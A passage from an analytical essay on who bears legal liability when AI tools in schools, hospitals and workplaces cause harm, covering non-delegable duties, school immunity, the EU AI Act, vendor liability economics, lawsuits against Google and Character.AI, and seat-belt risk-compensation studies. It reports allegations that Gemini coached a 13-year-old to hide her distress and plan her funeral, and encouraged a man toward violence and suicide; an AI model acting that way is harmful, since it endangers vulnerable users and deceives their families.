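Employers have carried a non-delegable duty for much longer than schools. In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal Co Ltd v English*, which Lord Sumption discussed in *Woodland*, the House of Lords held in the 1930s that an employer must provide a safe system of work and can't shed that duty by appointing someone else to perform it. At the time, workers generally couldn't sue their employer for a colleague's carelessness, and treating the duty as the employer's own got round this. Lord Macmillan said that a mine owner who lacks technical knowledge must appoint somebody who has it, but is still responsible "no matter how competent the agent selected". The Lords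 later applied the same rule to independent contractors in *McDermid v Nash Dredging*.

Few employers can evaluate a machine-learning system, so most are in the position of that mine owner. Suppose a warehouse buys cameras that stop a forklift truck when someone steps in front of it, and the vendor's careless update disables them on the night shift. An injured worker could sue the warehouse without showing that its managers should have known they were off. The duty doesn't cover a colleague's casual slip, such as misusing sound equipment. A wellbeing chatbot that an employer offers as a perk is a harder case, because it isn't obviously part of the system of work.

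For hospitals, this view began with Lord Justice Denning's minority opinion in *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951) that a hospital that accepts a patient is responsible for negligent treatment whether or not the doctor is its employee. His colleagues decided the case on ordinary vicarious liability. *Woodland* adopted his principle more than sixty years later, and Lady Hale observed that nobody in the case had seriously suggested that a patient's rights should depend on whether a careless nurse came from an agency.

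The taskforce applied this to an NHS trust (a body that runs public hospitals) that buys a diagnostic AI tool from a developer. The trust can't escape liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect. Mandagere explains that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the health care the trust has taken on. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to record why they used a tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. Having to write down their reasons will make it harder for clinicians to agree without thinking, although a busy department could reduce the record to a stock phrase.

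Some outsourced analysis falls outside the rule. Lord Sumption approved the dismissal of a claim against a hospital that had sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory, because the patient wasn't under the hospital's care. A clinic that only tells people about a symptom-checking app is probably in a similar position. If the clinic makes the app the first stage of its own appointments, its position is much closer to the NHS trust's.

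The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the taskforce's discussion of non-delegable duties was new in the final statement, and that an institution that pays damages may seek a contribution from whoever was at fault, such as the developer. Lord Blackburn described the same arrangement in 1881, saying that someone with such a duty may bargain for an indemnity from the contractor but "cannot thereby relieve himself from liability" to the people injured. The patient therefore doesn't have to argue over who built what, and the hospital bears the risk that the developer is insolvent or that the contract limits what the developer must pay.

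The duty can also push institutions to use AI. The taskforce thinks that professionals could be liable for failing to use it where a competent colleague would have. If most schools came to use monitoring software, a family might argue that a reasonable school would have used it.

### Public schools in the United States

American schools owe their students a duty of care, but in many states a family can't enforce it against a public school because the legislature has given public bodies immunity from some negligence claims.

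An Ohio case resembles the hypothetical one. Yaniel Rivera, aged 11, died by suicide at home in March 2022. According to his father, Victor Soler Jr., the boy had been watching obscene and harmful videos on a device that belonged to the Cleveland school district. A trial court let the father's suit go ahead, but Court News Ohio reports that the state's Eighth District appeals court reversed the decision. Ohio allows some claims over physical defects on school grounds, but the family hadn't shown a "physical defect" in the software or in how the district monitored it, or that any defect was on the district's grounds. The law firm Reminger also attributes the district's immunity to both the nature of the software and the place of death. If software can hardly ever have a physical defect, an Ohio family might lose even when a filter fails in a classroom.

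In Massachusetts, a school's liability can depend on whether it is public or private. The state's highest court has said that a university may, in certain circumstances, have a special relationship with a student and a duty to take reasonable measures to prevent suicide. A lawyer asked the state's Appeals Court to extend that duty to public schools. CommonWealth Beacon's *Court says social worker, school district not liable in student suicide* reports that the judges thought the argument "may have some force" but didn't decide it, because the state's Tort Claims Act protected the school. A private university that ignored an alert about a student could therefore face a claim that a public high school would avoid.

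Monitoring students at home might create a duty in the way that the Arizona district's crosswalk did, but California law makes that argument difficult. Under section 44808, as the law firm LCW describes it, a district that has made a "specific undertaking" to look after pupils away from school is responsible only while an employee is, or should be, supervising them directly. No employee directly supervises a pupil at home, whatever the monitoring contract promises. Legal Newsline reports that a state appeals panel also barred a suit against the Vallejo district over the off-campus suicide of an 11-year-old during the winter break, but let the family pursue its claims that the district failed to stop earlier bullying.

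Immunity usually doesn't cover very bad conduct. Education Week's *Federal Appeals Court Lets Lawsuit Proceed Against Educators in Student's Suicide* (2020) covers the death of Taye, a boy at Carson Elementary in Cincinnati. His parents sued the school system and several individuals, and two administrators claimed immunity. They denied any bullying at the school and said that the suicide was not foreseeable. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to dismiss the claims against them because their alleged behaviour was "egregious and clearly reckless".

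An alert could matter a great deal under that exception. If the software misses a message, staff were at worst careless to rely on it, and immunity may protect them. A principal who reads an alert with a student's name on it and does nothing is much easier to call reckless. Staff in a state with this exception therefore have a strong legal reason to answer alerts, but the district has little legal reason to find out how many students the software misses.

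### What regulators ask of the institution

Regulators can act before anyone is injured. In England, *Keeping children safe in education 2026* is statutory guidance, so schools must have regard to it. It requires a senior leader to review filtering and monitoring every year. SWGfL explains that earlier editions didn't expressly require this review, although the government's separate technical standards encouraged one. SWGfL reads the new rule as ending arrangements in which only a technical team or an outside provider was responsible. A school that skips the review or keeps no record of its checks isn't automatically negligent, but a family's lawyer would cite the guidance as evidence of what reasonable schools do.

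The Department for Education's *Filtering and monitoring* standard is more detailed. Schools should repeat the review when they introduce new technology, such as a generative AI tool, and after major software updates. The log of checks should show who did each check, when, what they tested and what happened as a result. The safeguarding lead should get a report at least weekly, and immediately for high-risk incidents. All staff in a room with pupils using devices should do some monitoring in person, even if the school also has monitoring software. These duties all fall on the school, unlike those in the product safety standards for AI.

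The most useful requirement may be that schools record each incident, what staff did and how it turned out. An inspector could then compare those records with the vendor's list of alerts to see how many alerts went unanswered.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, as well as on the companies that provide it. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. They must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their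 representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Complying with these rules doesn't excuse a deployer from its duties under national law, including any duty of care.

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended Act, also covers deployers who change what a product is for. A school that uses a general chatbot to mark final exams could legally become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's obligations. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must in most cases assess the effect of a high-risk system on people's fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how humans will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if things go wrong.

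Two large gaps limit how well these rules can keep institutions alert. First, they don't apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that a July 2026 amendment postponed most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Second, the amendment softened the duty to train staff. Organisations must now support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

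The other gap is in what counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page includes software that detects cheating in exams in the high-risk education category, but gives a system that monitors pupils in corridors and the cafeteria and alerts staff to bullying as an example outside it. Software that scans accounts for signs of self-harm would probably also fall outside the category, because it too has nothing to do with tests or grades. Article 26 would then give a school a detailed duty to oversee the cheating software but no duty to oversee the self-harm software.

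In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a narrower rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. From May 2025, the rule as issued required providers who take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision-support tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This duty fell on the provider even if a vendor had built the tool. The rule did not address tools that miss an illness equally often in every group of patients.

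### When the duty stays but the care doesn't

This view is right that buying a product seldom ends a duty, but a duty influences behaviour only if someone is likely to enforce it or the people who hold it take it seriously anyway.

An institution that keeps the whole duty may still skip a worthwhile precaution. Suppose the clinic that was deciding whether to hire a part-time nurse for $50,000 a year must pay every valid claim in full, with no help from the vendor, and that her checks on the AI tool would spare patients $80,000 of harm a year. If only half of the injured patients ever claim, she saves the clinic $40,000, so a clinic that thinks only of money won't hire her. The result is the same as when the vendor had agreed to pay half of every claim. Patients may well not claim, because many will never learn that software read their scan first, or that a person would have caught what it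 missed.

Non-delegable duties still give institutions a financial reason to check on their vendors where ordinary negligence law doesn't. Suppose a vendor's carelessness would injure two pupils over ten years, at a cost of £300,000 each, and a member of staff would prevent one of the injuries by reading a sample of conversations, which would cost £200,000 over the decade. If the school is liable for its vendor's carelessness, the sampling saves it £300,000 and is worth paying for. Under the ordinary rule on contractors, a school that had chosen its vendor carefully and supervised its pupils reasonably would owe nothing for either injury, so it would save nothing by sampling.

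A full indemnity would remove the school's incentive again, because the vendor would reimburse the £300,000. The injured pupils would still be better off than under the ordinary rule, since they could claim from the school even if the vendor had gone out of business. A non-delegable duty is therefore more reliable as a guarantee of compensation than as an incentive for the school to keep monitoring the safety feature.

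Where a public school is immune, it may still have a duty in principle and its staff may well honour it, but a court won't order the school to compensate the family when they don't. Districts can also respond to lawsuits by promising less. Maddison Ocheltree, a 12-year-old, had threatened suicide months before she died, and her parents sued. Good Morning America quotes one of the family's lawyers as saying that the school took "a very hard-lined position that they just had no duty" to report a text message. The district said it couldn't comment on a pending lawsuit. According to the lawyer, it has since changed its policy so that telling parents is "discretionary".

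## The view that the vendor should carry more of the liability

On a fourth view, vendors should pay for more of the harm their products cause or fail to prevent, whether or not a family can also sue the institution. A family that can't sue a public school may still be able to sue the company that sold the school its software, because the laws that protect public bodies don't usually protect private vendors. Most people who hold this view want vendors to be liable as well as institutions, so the view is compatible with the non-delegable duty that *Woodland* put on English schools.

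The economic case comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Applied to AI products, the argument runs as follows:

1. The vendor decides how the product behaves. It chooses the model, sets the defaults and releases updates, often without asking its customers.
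2. The vendor holds the logs and hears complaints from every customer, so it can recognise a fault that any one school would see once, if at all.
3. A single repair by the vendor protects everyone who uses the product.
4. Companies prevent more harm when they have to pay for it.
5. At present vendors pay for too little of it.

Suppose 5,000 schools use a homework chatbot that doesn't recognise slang for self-harm. Each school could find the fault with $2,000 of testing, for a total of $10 million, but would then have to ask the vendor to fix it. The vendor could run the same tests once for perhaps $200,000. If the fault leads to one serious injury a year for every 1,000 schools, the vendor will hear of about five cases a year, while a typical school will never have one.

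The vendor can repair a classifier that misses slang more cheaply than the school can, but the school can fix an alert that nobody reads far more cheaply than the vendor. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 by asking which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A school might correctly judge that a feature is dangerous but have no way to remove it.

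The last premise is about bargaining as much as law. If schools could negotiate freely, they could use contracts to make vendors pay for failures. Some vendors will agree to this. Keierleber reports in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* that Microsoft has accepted a teachers' union's contract terms that let districts seek damages. Google has been less accommodating in its dealings with schools.

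### Who could switch off Google's AI

Google's search engine includes AI Overviews, which are generated summaries shown with the search results, and AI Mode, which works like a chatbot. Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026), which reprints long extracts from a New York Times report, says that school administrators could turn YouTube or the Gemini app on or off for each grade but complained that they could not disable the two AI features in Search. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* found no documented setting that lets parents remove the AI answers from a child's account and keep the ordinary results.

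The lack of an off switch matters more if the features are unsafe. Common Sense Media gave them its worst rating, "Unacceptable Risk", after they failed in all five categories of severe harm it tested, including missed suicide risk. Google told PBS News that the tests used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" and that parents can turn Search off. Google thus disputes the risk but concedes the point about control, since a parent who wants to avoid the AI has to give up the search engine.

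On 3 November 2026, Google announced new rules for schools in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). From early 2027, Search, Gemini and several other products will be off for student accounts in American schools until an administrator turns them on. But a school that refuses the AI will lose Search as well. "Search and AI are deeply integrated," said Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, as quoted in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026). Schools that turn Search on can choose only between the existing AI features and a new one designed to help with schoolwork.

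Google has only partial control over its AI features in schools. Los Angeles, which had restricted students' use of AI in September, disabled AI Mode at the start of the school year and AI Overviews in November, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) notes that the district reportedly used another company's app to block the summaries. A district with a large technical staff can evidently work around a vendor's defaults, but one with two technicians may not learn that a feature exists until students are using it. In KQED's *Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI* (2026), one parent said teachers have to "play Whack-a-Mole" when Google turns on new AI features.

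Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, Google is better placed than most schools to deal with the risks of AI in Search. A school can weigh those risks, but the only way Google lets it act on them is to give up a search engine that its lessons may depend on. Google says it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms, including the ability to manage access. Schools do have that control over Search as a whole, and this would be a good defence if they could also refuse the AI separately.

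The new policy might still help Google in court, because an administrator will now have explicitly turned the AI on. In an earlier privacy suit, Google argued that it didn't need parents' consent to collect students' data because it had the schools' consent, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss edtech privacy suit for collecting K-12 students' data* (2025). It could similarly argue that a school that turned on Search had accepted the risks. Schools could reply, as Los Angeles school board member Kelly Gonez has said, that the policy aims to "hold school districts hostage".

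### The Charlotte lawsuit

In November 2026 the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Charlotte, North Carolina, referred to as Emma in the complaint, sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Emma survived. No court has ruled on the allegations.

According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, AI Mode appeared in Emma's search results on her school Chromebook, and she began using it heavily in December 2025. By March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. The complaint alleges that Gemini, the model behind AI Mode, persuaded her that she had several serious psychological disorders, coached her to hide her distress from her family and helped her plan her own funeral.

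In mid-March, according to The New York Times, the school warned Emma's parents that she was in "imminent danger" of self-harm. The warning came from another company's monitoring software. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), a summary of the complaint, says that on 17 March the software flagged a document titled "Funeral" that Emma had started on 13 February. Her lawyers say that the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier but was still on the list because someone had misconfigured the software. They say this counsellor alerted the parents. Her mother logged in to Emma's school account and saw her writing a suicide note, and her father intervened. The complaint says that Google's products never issued an alert.

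If the allegations are true, they fit the argument for vendor liability closely. Google decided to put Gemini into Search and chose the model. The complaint cites tests by KORA, an independent research group, in which that model handled teenagers' mental health problems appropriately only 7% of the time. Google could have run similar tests once, before release, on behalf of every school. The family also alleges that Google gives adults with personal accounts full transcripts of their chats but withholds them for student accounts. If so, her teachers couldn't read her conversations and could hardly have supervised them.

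Google might respond that Emma would have found a chatbot anyway. Education Week (2026) reports that nearly all of one educator's students could already reach Gemini on their smartphones. If that were true of Emma, the family would struggle to prove that she wouldn't have been harmed without the Chromebook. According to the complaint, the Chromebook was her only access.

The monitoring alert complicates the case for placing all the liability on Google. Someone at the school or the monitoring company had left a former counsellor on the alert list, and by luck the counsellor was still paying attention. A court that wanted to divide the blame would ask whether the software had sent earlier alerts to the same address and who was supposed to update the list. The family has sued neither the school nor the monitoring company.

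Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that the case has moved to a federal court in California. The family argues that Google is strictly liable for a defective design, which means they don't have to prove carelessness. California allows such claims over products but North Carolina doesn't, so which state's law applies could decide some of the claims.

On 1 December parents from eight states filed a second suit, a class action in a federal court in Marshall, Texas, that seeks no damages. Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026) reports that they want Google either to remove Gemini from its education products or to let schools and parents decide whether students use it. Google said it would review the claims. A win would let schools turn Gemini off, which they cannot do now, but it would also weaken the case for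 making Google pay for whatever happened after a school left it on.

### What courts and lawmakers have accepted

Families have had some success in suing chatbot companies, but mostly at early stages. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets users talk to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide in February 2024. She also sued Google, which had re-hired the startup's founders and licensed some of its technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder reports that the court let the case proceed and rejected the companies' free-speech defence. In the same May 2025 ruling, Judge Anne Conway let Garcia treat the app as a product where her claims concerned its design.

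No jury tested those claims. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle the lawsuit and similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The settlements may compensate the families, but they leave open whether the companies were legally responsible. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that court rulings could set standards for AI before Congress does, though this can happen only if some cases reach a ruling.

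A lawsuit described in *Google's AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love* (Angelo, 2026) could help settle whether a crisis message is enough to meet a vendor's duty of care. A father alleges that Gemini encouraged his 36-year-old son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Google, quoted by Wallman in the Miami Herald, says the exchanges were fantasy role-play and that Gemini referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. If a court accepts that repeated referrals were reasonable care, vendors will have an easy defence, but if it holds that Gemini should have ended the conversation, they will have a reason to build stronger safeguards.

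Workplace software has led to a different kind of claim against vendors. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday for discrimination. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

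In *Mobley v. Workday*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California ruled in July 2024 that Mobley could sue Workday as the employers' agent. He had plausibly alleged that employers handed its software the traditional hiring task of rejecting some applicants and putting others forward. A spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants would be different, because the spreadsheet's maker takes no part in the choice. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

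The agent theory suits the fourth view because it adds a defendant without releasing the employer. But it rests on anti-discrimination statutes that cover employers' agents, so it wouldn't automatically help a pupil or patient who claims that a vendor was careless.

The European Union has changed the law more directly. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI that runs on the vendor's servers. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Several provisions match the argument from control:

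- A vendor can be liable for a defect that appears after the sale if the product is still under its control, for example through updates.
- A court can order the vendor to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presume that the product was defective.
- The vendor can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.
- For a product whose very purpose is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to do so.

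The last of these could matter a great deal for monitoring software. A missed message wouldn't by itself prove a defect or negligence, but the vendor would have to explain it. Chatbots raise a harder question, because the directive's preamble says information is not a product. A vendor might argue that bad advice from a chatbot is only information, like an error in an e-book. The family would reply that the defect lies in the software that generated the advice.

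### If the vendor pays for everything

Tort economists have long objected to putting all the cost on one side when both sides can prevent harm. If drivers pay for every accident whatever pedestrians do, drivers take care, but pedestrians have less financial reason to look before crossing. Economists call this a problem of bilateral precaution, and John Prather Brown set it out formally in 1973.

Schools and clinics hold information that vendors lack. A school counsellor may know that a boy's parents are divorcing and that he has stopped eating lunch with his friends, while the vendor sees "I'm done" typed after a maths problem. Only the school can call him out of class and talk to him. If the vendor pays for every injury, the school has no financial reason to use what it knows.

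The liability rule can matter a lot, as in this invented example of a district with 100 schools. The vendor can test every update properly, and the district's share of the cost is $10,000 a year. The district can also pay someone $20,000 a year to check that the right people receive alerts and respond to them.

| Who takes care | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
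| Vendor only | $60,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| District only | $60,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

It is best for both sides to take care, but they may not if each considers only its own costs. If the vendor pays for all harm, it will test its updates, but the district won't spend $20,000 on the checker, and the total will be $70,000. If the district pays for all harm, it will hire the checker, but the vendor won't test, and the total will be $80,000. Calabresi's principle leads to the better of these two rules, but the total is still $10,000 a year higher than if both took care, and there is twice as much harm.

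Splitting every bill equally fails for the same reason the clinic's half indemnity does. Once the vendor is testing, paying the checker $20,000 would save the district only $15,000.

The economic objection to vendor liability assumes that the institution knows the person better than the vendor does. Teachers usually do know a pupil better than a company does, but if the complaint in Emma's case is accurate, Google's servers held thousands of messages about her despair that neither her school nor her parents could see. The objection is much weaker where the vendor has more information about the person than the institution does.

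### How comparative fault answers the objection

Under comparative fault, a court assigns each party a percentage of the blame and divides the damages accordingly. If a vendor released an untested update and a school ignored alerts, the vendor might pay 70% of a $1 million award and the school 30%. Unlike an equal split, this ties what the school pays to its own conduct.

In the example, suppose the vendor pays for all harm unless the district was careless, in which case they share it according to blame. If the vendor tests its updates but the district doesn't hire the checker, expected harm is $60,000. Hiring her costs $20,000, so the district saves money by doing so if a court would otherwise put more than a third of the blame on it. Once the district hires her, the vendor still has a reason to test, because testing costs $10,000 and cuts the harm it must pay for from $60,000 to $30,000.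 Both take care, the total cost of harm and precautions falls to $60,000, and the vendor compensates people who are injured when nobody was careless.

Brown's pedestrians have an obvious reason to look both ways if they can't recover damages, because they bear the injuries themselves, whereas a careless school's pupils are the ones who get hurt. A rule that made only the vendor liable, and only for its own carelessness, could therefore give a pedestrian good reasons to take care but would give the school no financial reason to do so. For the school to have one, somebody has to be able to make it pay its share.

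In England, a vendor that compensates an injured pupil can claim a contribution from a careless school, just as the school can from the vendor. Under the EU directive, a school's carelessness doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the injured person, but national law may let the vendor recover part of the money from the school.

### Where comparative fault fails

This view fails most clearly when the institution is immune. Suppose a jury awards an injured student $1 million and blames the vendor for 60% of the harm and an immune public school for 40%. If each party owes only its own share, the student gets $600,000. If the vendor must also cover the school's share, the student gets the whole award, but the vendor pays for the school's carelessness, which it couldn't prevent. The school pays nothing under either rule, so neither gives the school a reason to check its alerts.

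California uses a mixture, in which each defendant at fault can have to pay all of the financial losses but only its own share of the damages for suffering, so the student in the example would get $720,000. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right* (1992), the California Supreme Court applied this to a teenager who injured his hand in a grape harvester at work. His employer was immune from the suit, but its share of the blame still reduced what the manufacturer owed him for suffering. If courts treated an immune school in the same way, students would bear part of the cost of their school's carelessness.

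Courts can also divide blame only for conduct they can observe. Steven Shavell, an economist of accident law, has made the general point that negligence rules affect only the kinds of care that courts can observe. There may be a record of a vendor's test results and a school's unanswered alerts, but there is seldom one of an institution reducing its own efforts.

Injured people may also bear some of the blame. Defendants in suicide cases can argue that the person made a choice, that the parents should have noticed, or that the user broke the product's terms. North Carolina still follows the older rule of contributory negligence, under which an injured person's own carelessness can defeat the whole claim. Its courts presume that children between 7 and 14 can't be careless in this sense, but that presumption doesn't cover older teenagers.

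Another worry is that liability could lead vendors to offer fewer safety features. If a company is liable when its alerts fail but not when it offers none, its cheapest option is to offer none. Emma's family avoids this problem by treating the absence of alerts as a fault in itself. If courts agree, vendors couldn't escape liability by leaving alerts out, although small vendors might stop selling to schools.

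Finally, comparative fault is likely to influence vendors more than institutions, because any one school is rarely sued. At one serious injury a year for every 1,000 schools, a vendor serving 5,000 schools can expect five claims a year and will budget for them. A district with three schools can expect one about every 330 years. The district may also be insured, and its premium will be the same whether or not anyone reads the alerts, unless the insurer asks about it.

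## Whether people take less care once safety technology arrives

Since the 1970s researchers have argued, mostly about cars, over whether people engage in risk compensation, which means taking less care because a safety measure makes an activity feel or be safer. A driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the car in front more closely. If most people respond like this, vendor safety features could displace a school's own safeguards even where the school has plenty of money and nobody else would pay for an injury.

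### How much of the benefit people give back

Suppose a road has 100 crashes a year, and one crash in ten seriously injures the driver. A new device in every car halves that risk. Drivers who feel safer may then drive faster and crash more often, which would offset some or all of the benefit.

| How drivers respond | Crashes | Drivers injured | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 100 | 10 | |
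| They drive as before | 100 | 5 | None |
| They take somewhat more risks | 140 | 7 | Partial |
| They take many more risks | 200 | 10 | Full |
| They become reckless | 240 | 12 | More than full |

With a partial offset, careless driving brings back two of the five injuries the device would have prevented, but drivers are still safer than they were without it. Crashes would have to double to cancel the benefit of a device that halves the risk of injury in a crash. If the device cut that risk by only 10%, a rise in crashes of about 11% would cancel its benefit.

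The table covers only injuries to drivers. Suppose one crash in 25 also injures a pedestrian, whom the device does not protect. When crashes rise from 100 to 140, injuries to drivers still fall from 10 to 7, but injuries to pedestrians rise from 4 to 5.6. By driving faster, the drivers give up some of their extra safety and put pedestrians at greater risk.

### Car safety rules and seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual braking systems and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset virtually all of this benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists died, as the economics website Econlib explains. Peltzman tentatively suggested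 that drivers drove more "intensely" because they were less likely to die in a crash.

Critics challenged Peltzman's data, model and conclusion. H. C. Joksch rebuilt Peltzman's equations in *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976) and found them too unstable to use for predictions, a serious problem because Peltzman's conclusions rested partly on predictions. Peltzman's reply appeared with the critique. Robertson (1977) argued in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that data Peltzman hadn't considered showed that the standards were saving lives. Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* and found little or no offset.

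Other economists found that drivers offset only part of the safety benefit. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, saw some response from drivers, but the engineering benefits seemed to far outweigh it. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, found that the response reduced the benefit, though they couldn't measure it precisely. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), most tests of car safety policies have found some offset, but the majority relied on totals for whole countries or states. Such totals also change with the weather, drinking and the mix of vehicles, so it is hard to isolate drivers' response to a new rule.

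Seat-belt laws offered a better test, because American states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), compared all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They tested for risk compensation by looking at deaths among people whom a driver's seat belt doesn't protect. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists should die as more drivers buckle up.

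Some earlier studies had found that pattern. But people are more likely to wear a belt when the roads are dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by looking only at the increases in belt use that the laws had caused. They reproduced some of the earlier results, but the effect on people outside the car was no longer significant after this correction. They also estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use saved 136 lives a year, and that raising it from 68% to 90% would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, and that number would have to rise by around 30% to cancel even the lower estimate.

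The result has held up fairly well. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced it and added 22 years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates showed no effect on people outside cars. The main exception was that when they gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates linked a switch to stricter enforcement with more deaths outside cars. Less careful driving could therefore still offset a small part of the laws' benefit, but it looks very unlikely to offset all of it.

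Experiments on individual drivers are less reassuring. The trade magazine ISHN describes a Dutch study in which people who didn't usually wear seat belts put them on at the experimenter's request. With the belt on, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. These people were probably unusual drivers to begin with, and a change seen on a first drive with a belt may fade.

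### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. One study of past German crashes predicted that the brakes could prevent 10% to 15% of severe crashes. In the early 1980s researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with and without them. The two groups crashed about equally often, though in different ways. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

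The Munich team was testing a theory by the psychologist Gerald Wilde called risk homeostasis, which holds that each person has a target level of risk and adjusts their behaviour to stay at it. If Wilde were right, people would eventually cancel out the whole benefit of any safety measure that didn't change their target. The Munich result fits the theory, but the seat-belt results don't.

American crash data at first resembled Munich's. One analysis found that anti-lock brakes reduced fatal crashes between vehicles on wet roads by 24%, but that fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road rose by 28%. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wanted to know whether drivers were going faster because they trusted the brakes. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) describes how researchers stood on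 overpasses above four Ohio highways with laser speed guns and video cameras. They recorded nearly 10,000 number plates and used registration records to identify the cars with anti-lock brakes.

Cars with the brakes went slightly faster at every site, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that drivers weren't adapting to the brakes in the real world. That goes further than their data, because they measured only speed, in daylight, on divided highways. Econlib reports later studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to follow the car in front more closely, which speed measurements can't detect. But a newer NHTSA analysis in 2000 suggested that the brakes helped prevent most types of crash, including run-off-road crashes. So the Munich result may be weak evidence about ordinary drivers or later brakes.

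In an earlier test-track experiment, 20 drivers heard about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and then practised emergency stops with them. They drove faster than people with ordinary brakes. Another 20 heard the same explanation but didn't practise, and did not drive significantly faster. Most drivers on the road were more like the second group or knew even less. In a national survey, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their own car had anti-lock brakes, and 65% of those whose cars did have them had received no instruction on their benefits.

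### Racing drivers

Motor racing avoids many of the problems with road data. The economist Russell Sobel, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), explained that stock-car racing let him compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) used races in NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, and estimated that making cars 10% safer led to about 2% more reckless driving (quoted in Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015).

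If 2% more recklessness means 2% more crashes, and each crash is 10% less likely to injure the driver, driver injuries fall by 8.2% rather than 10% (0.9 × 1.02 = 0.918). The extra recklessness offsets a little under a fifth of the benefit.

In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied a NASCAR rule that required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. The restraint nearly eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but the number of accidents per race rose, and so did the danger to spectators and pit crews. The restraint protected only the person choosing how fast to go, so spectators and pit crews were in the same position as the pedestrians in the invented example.

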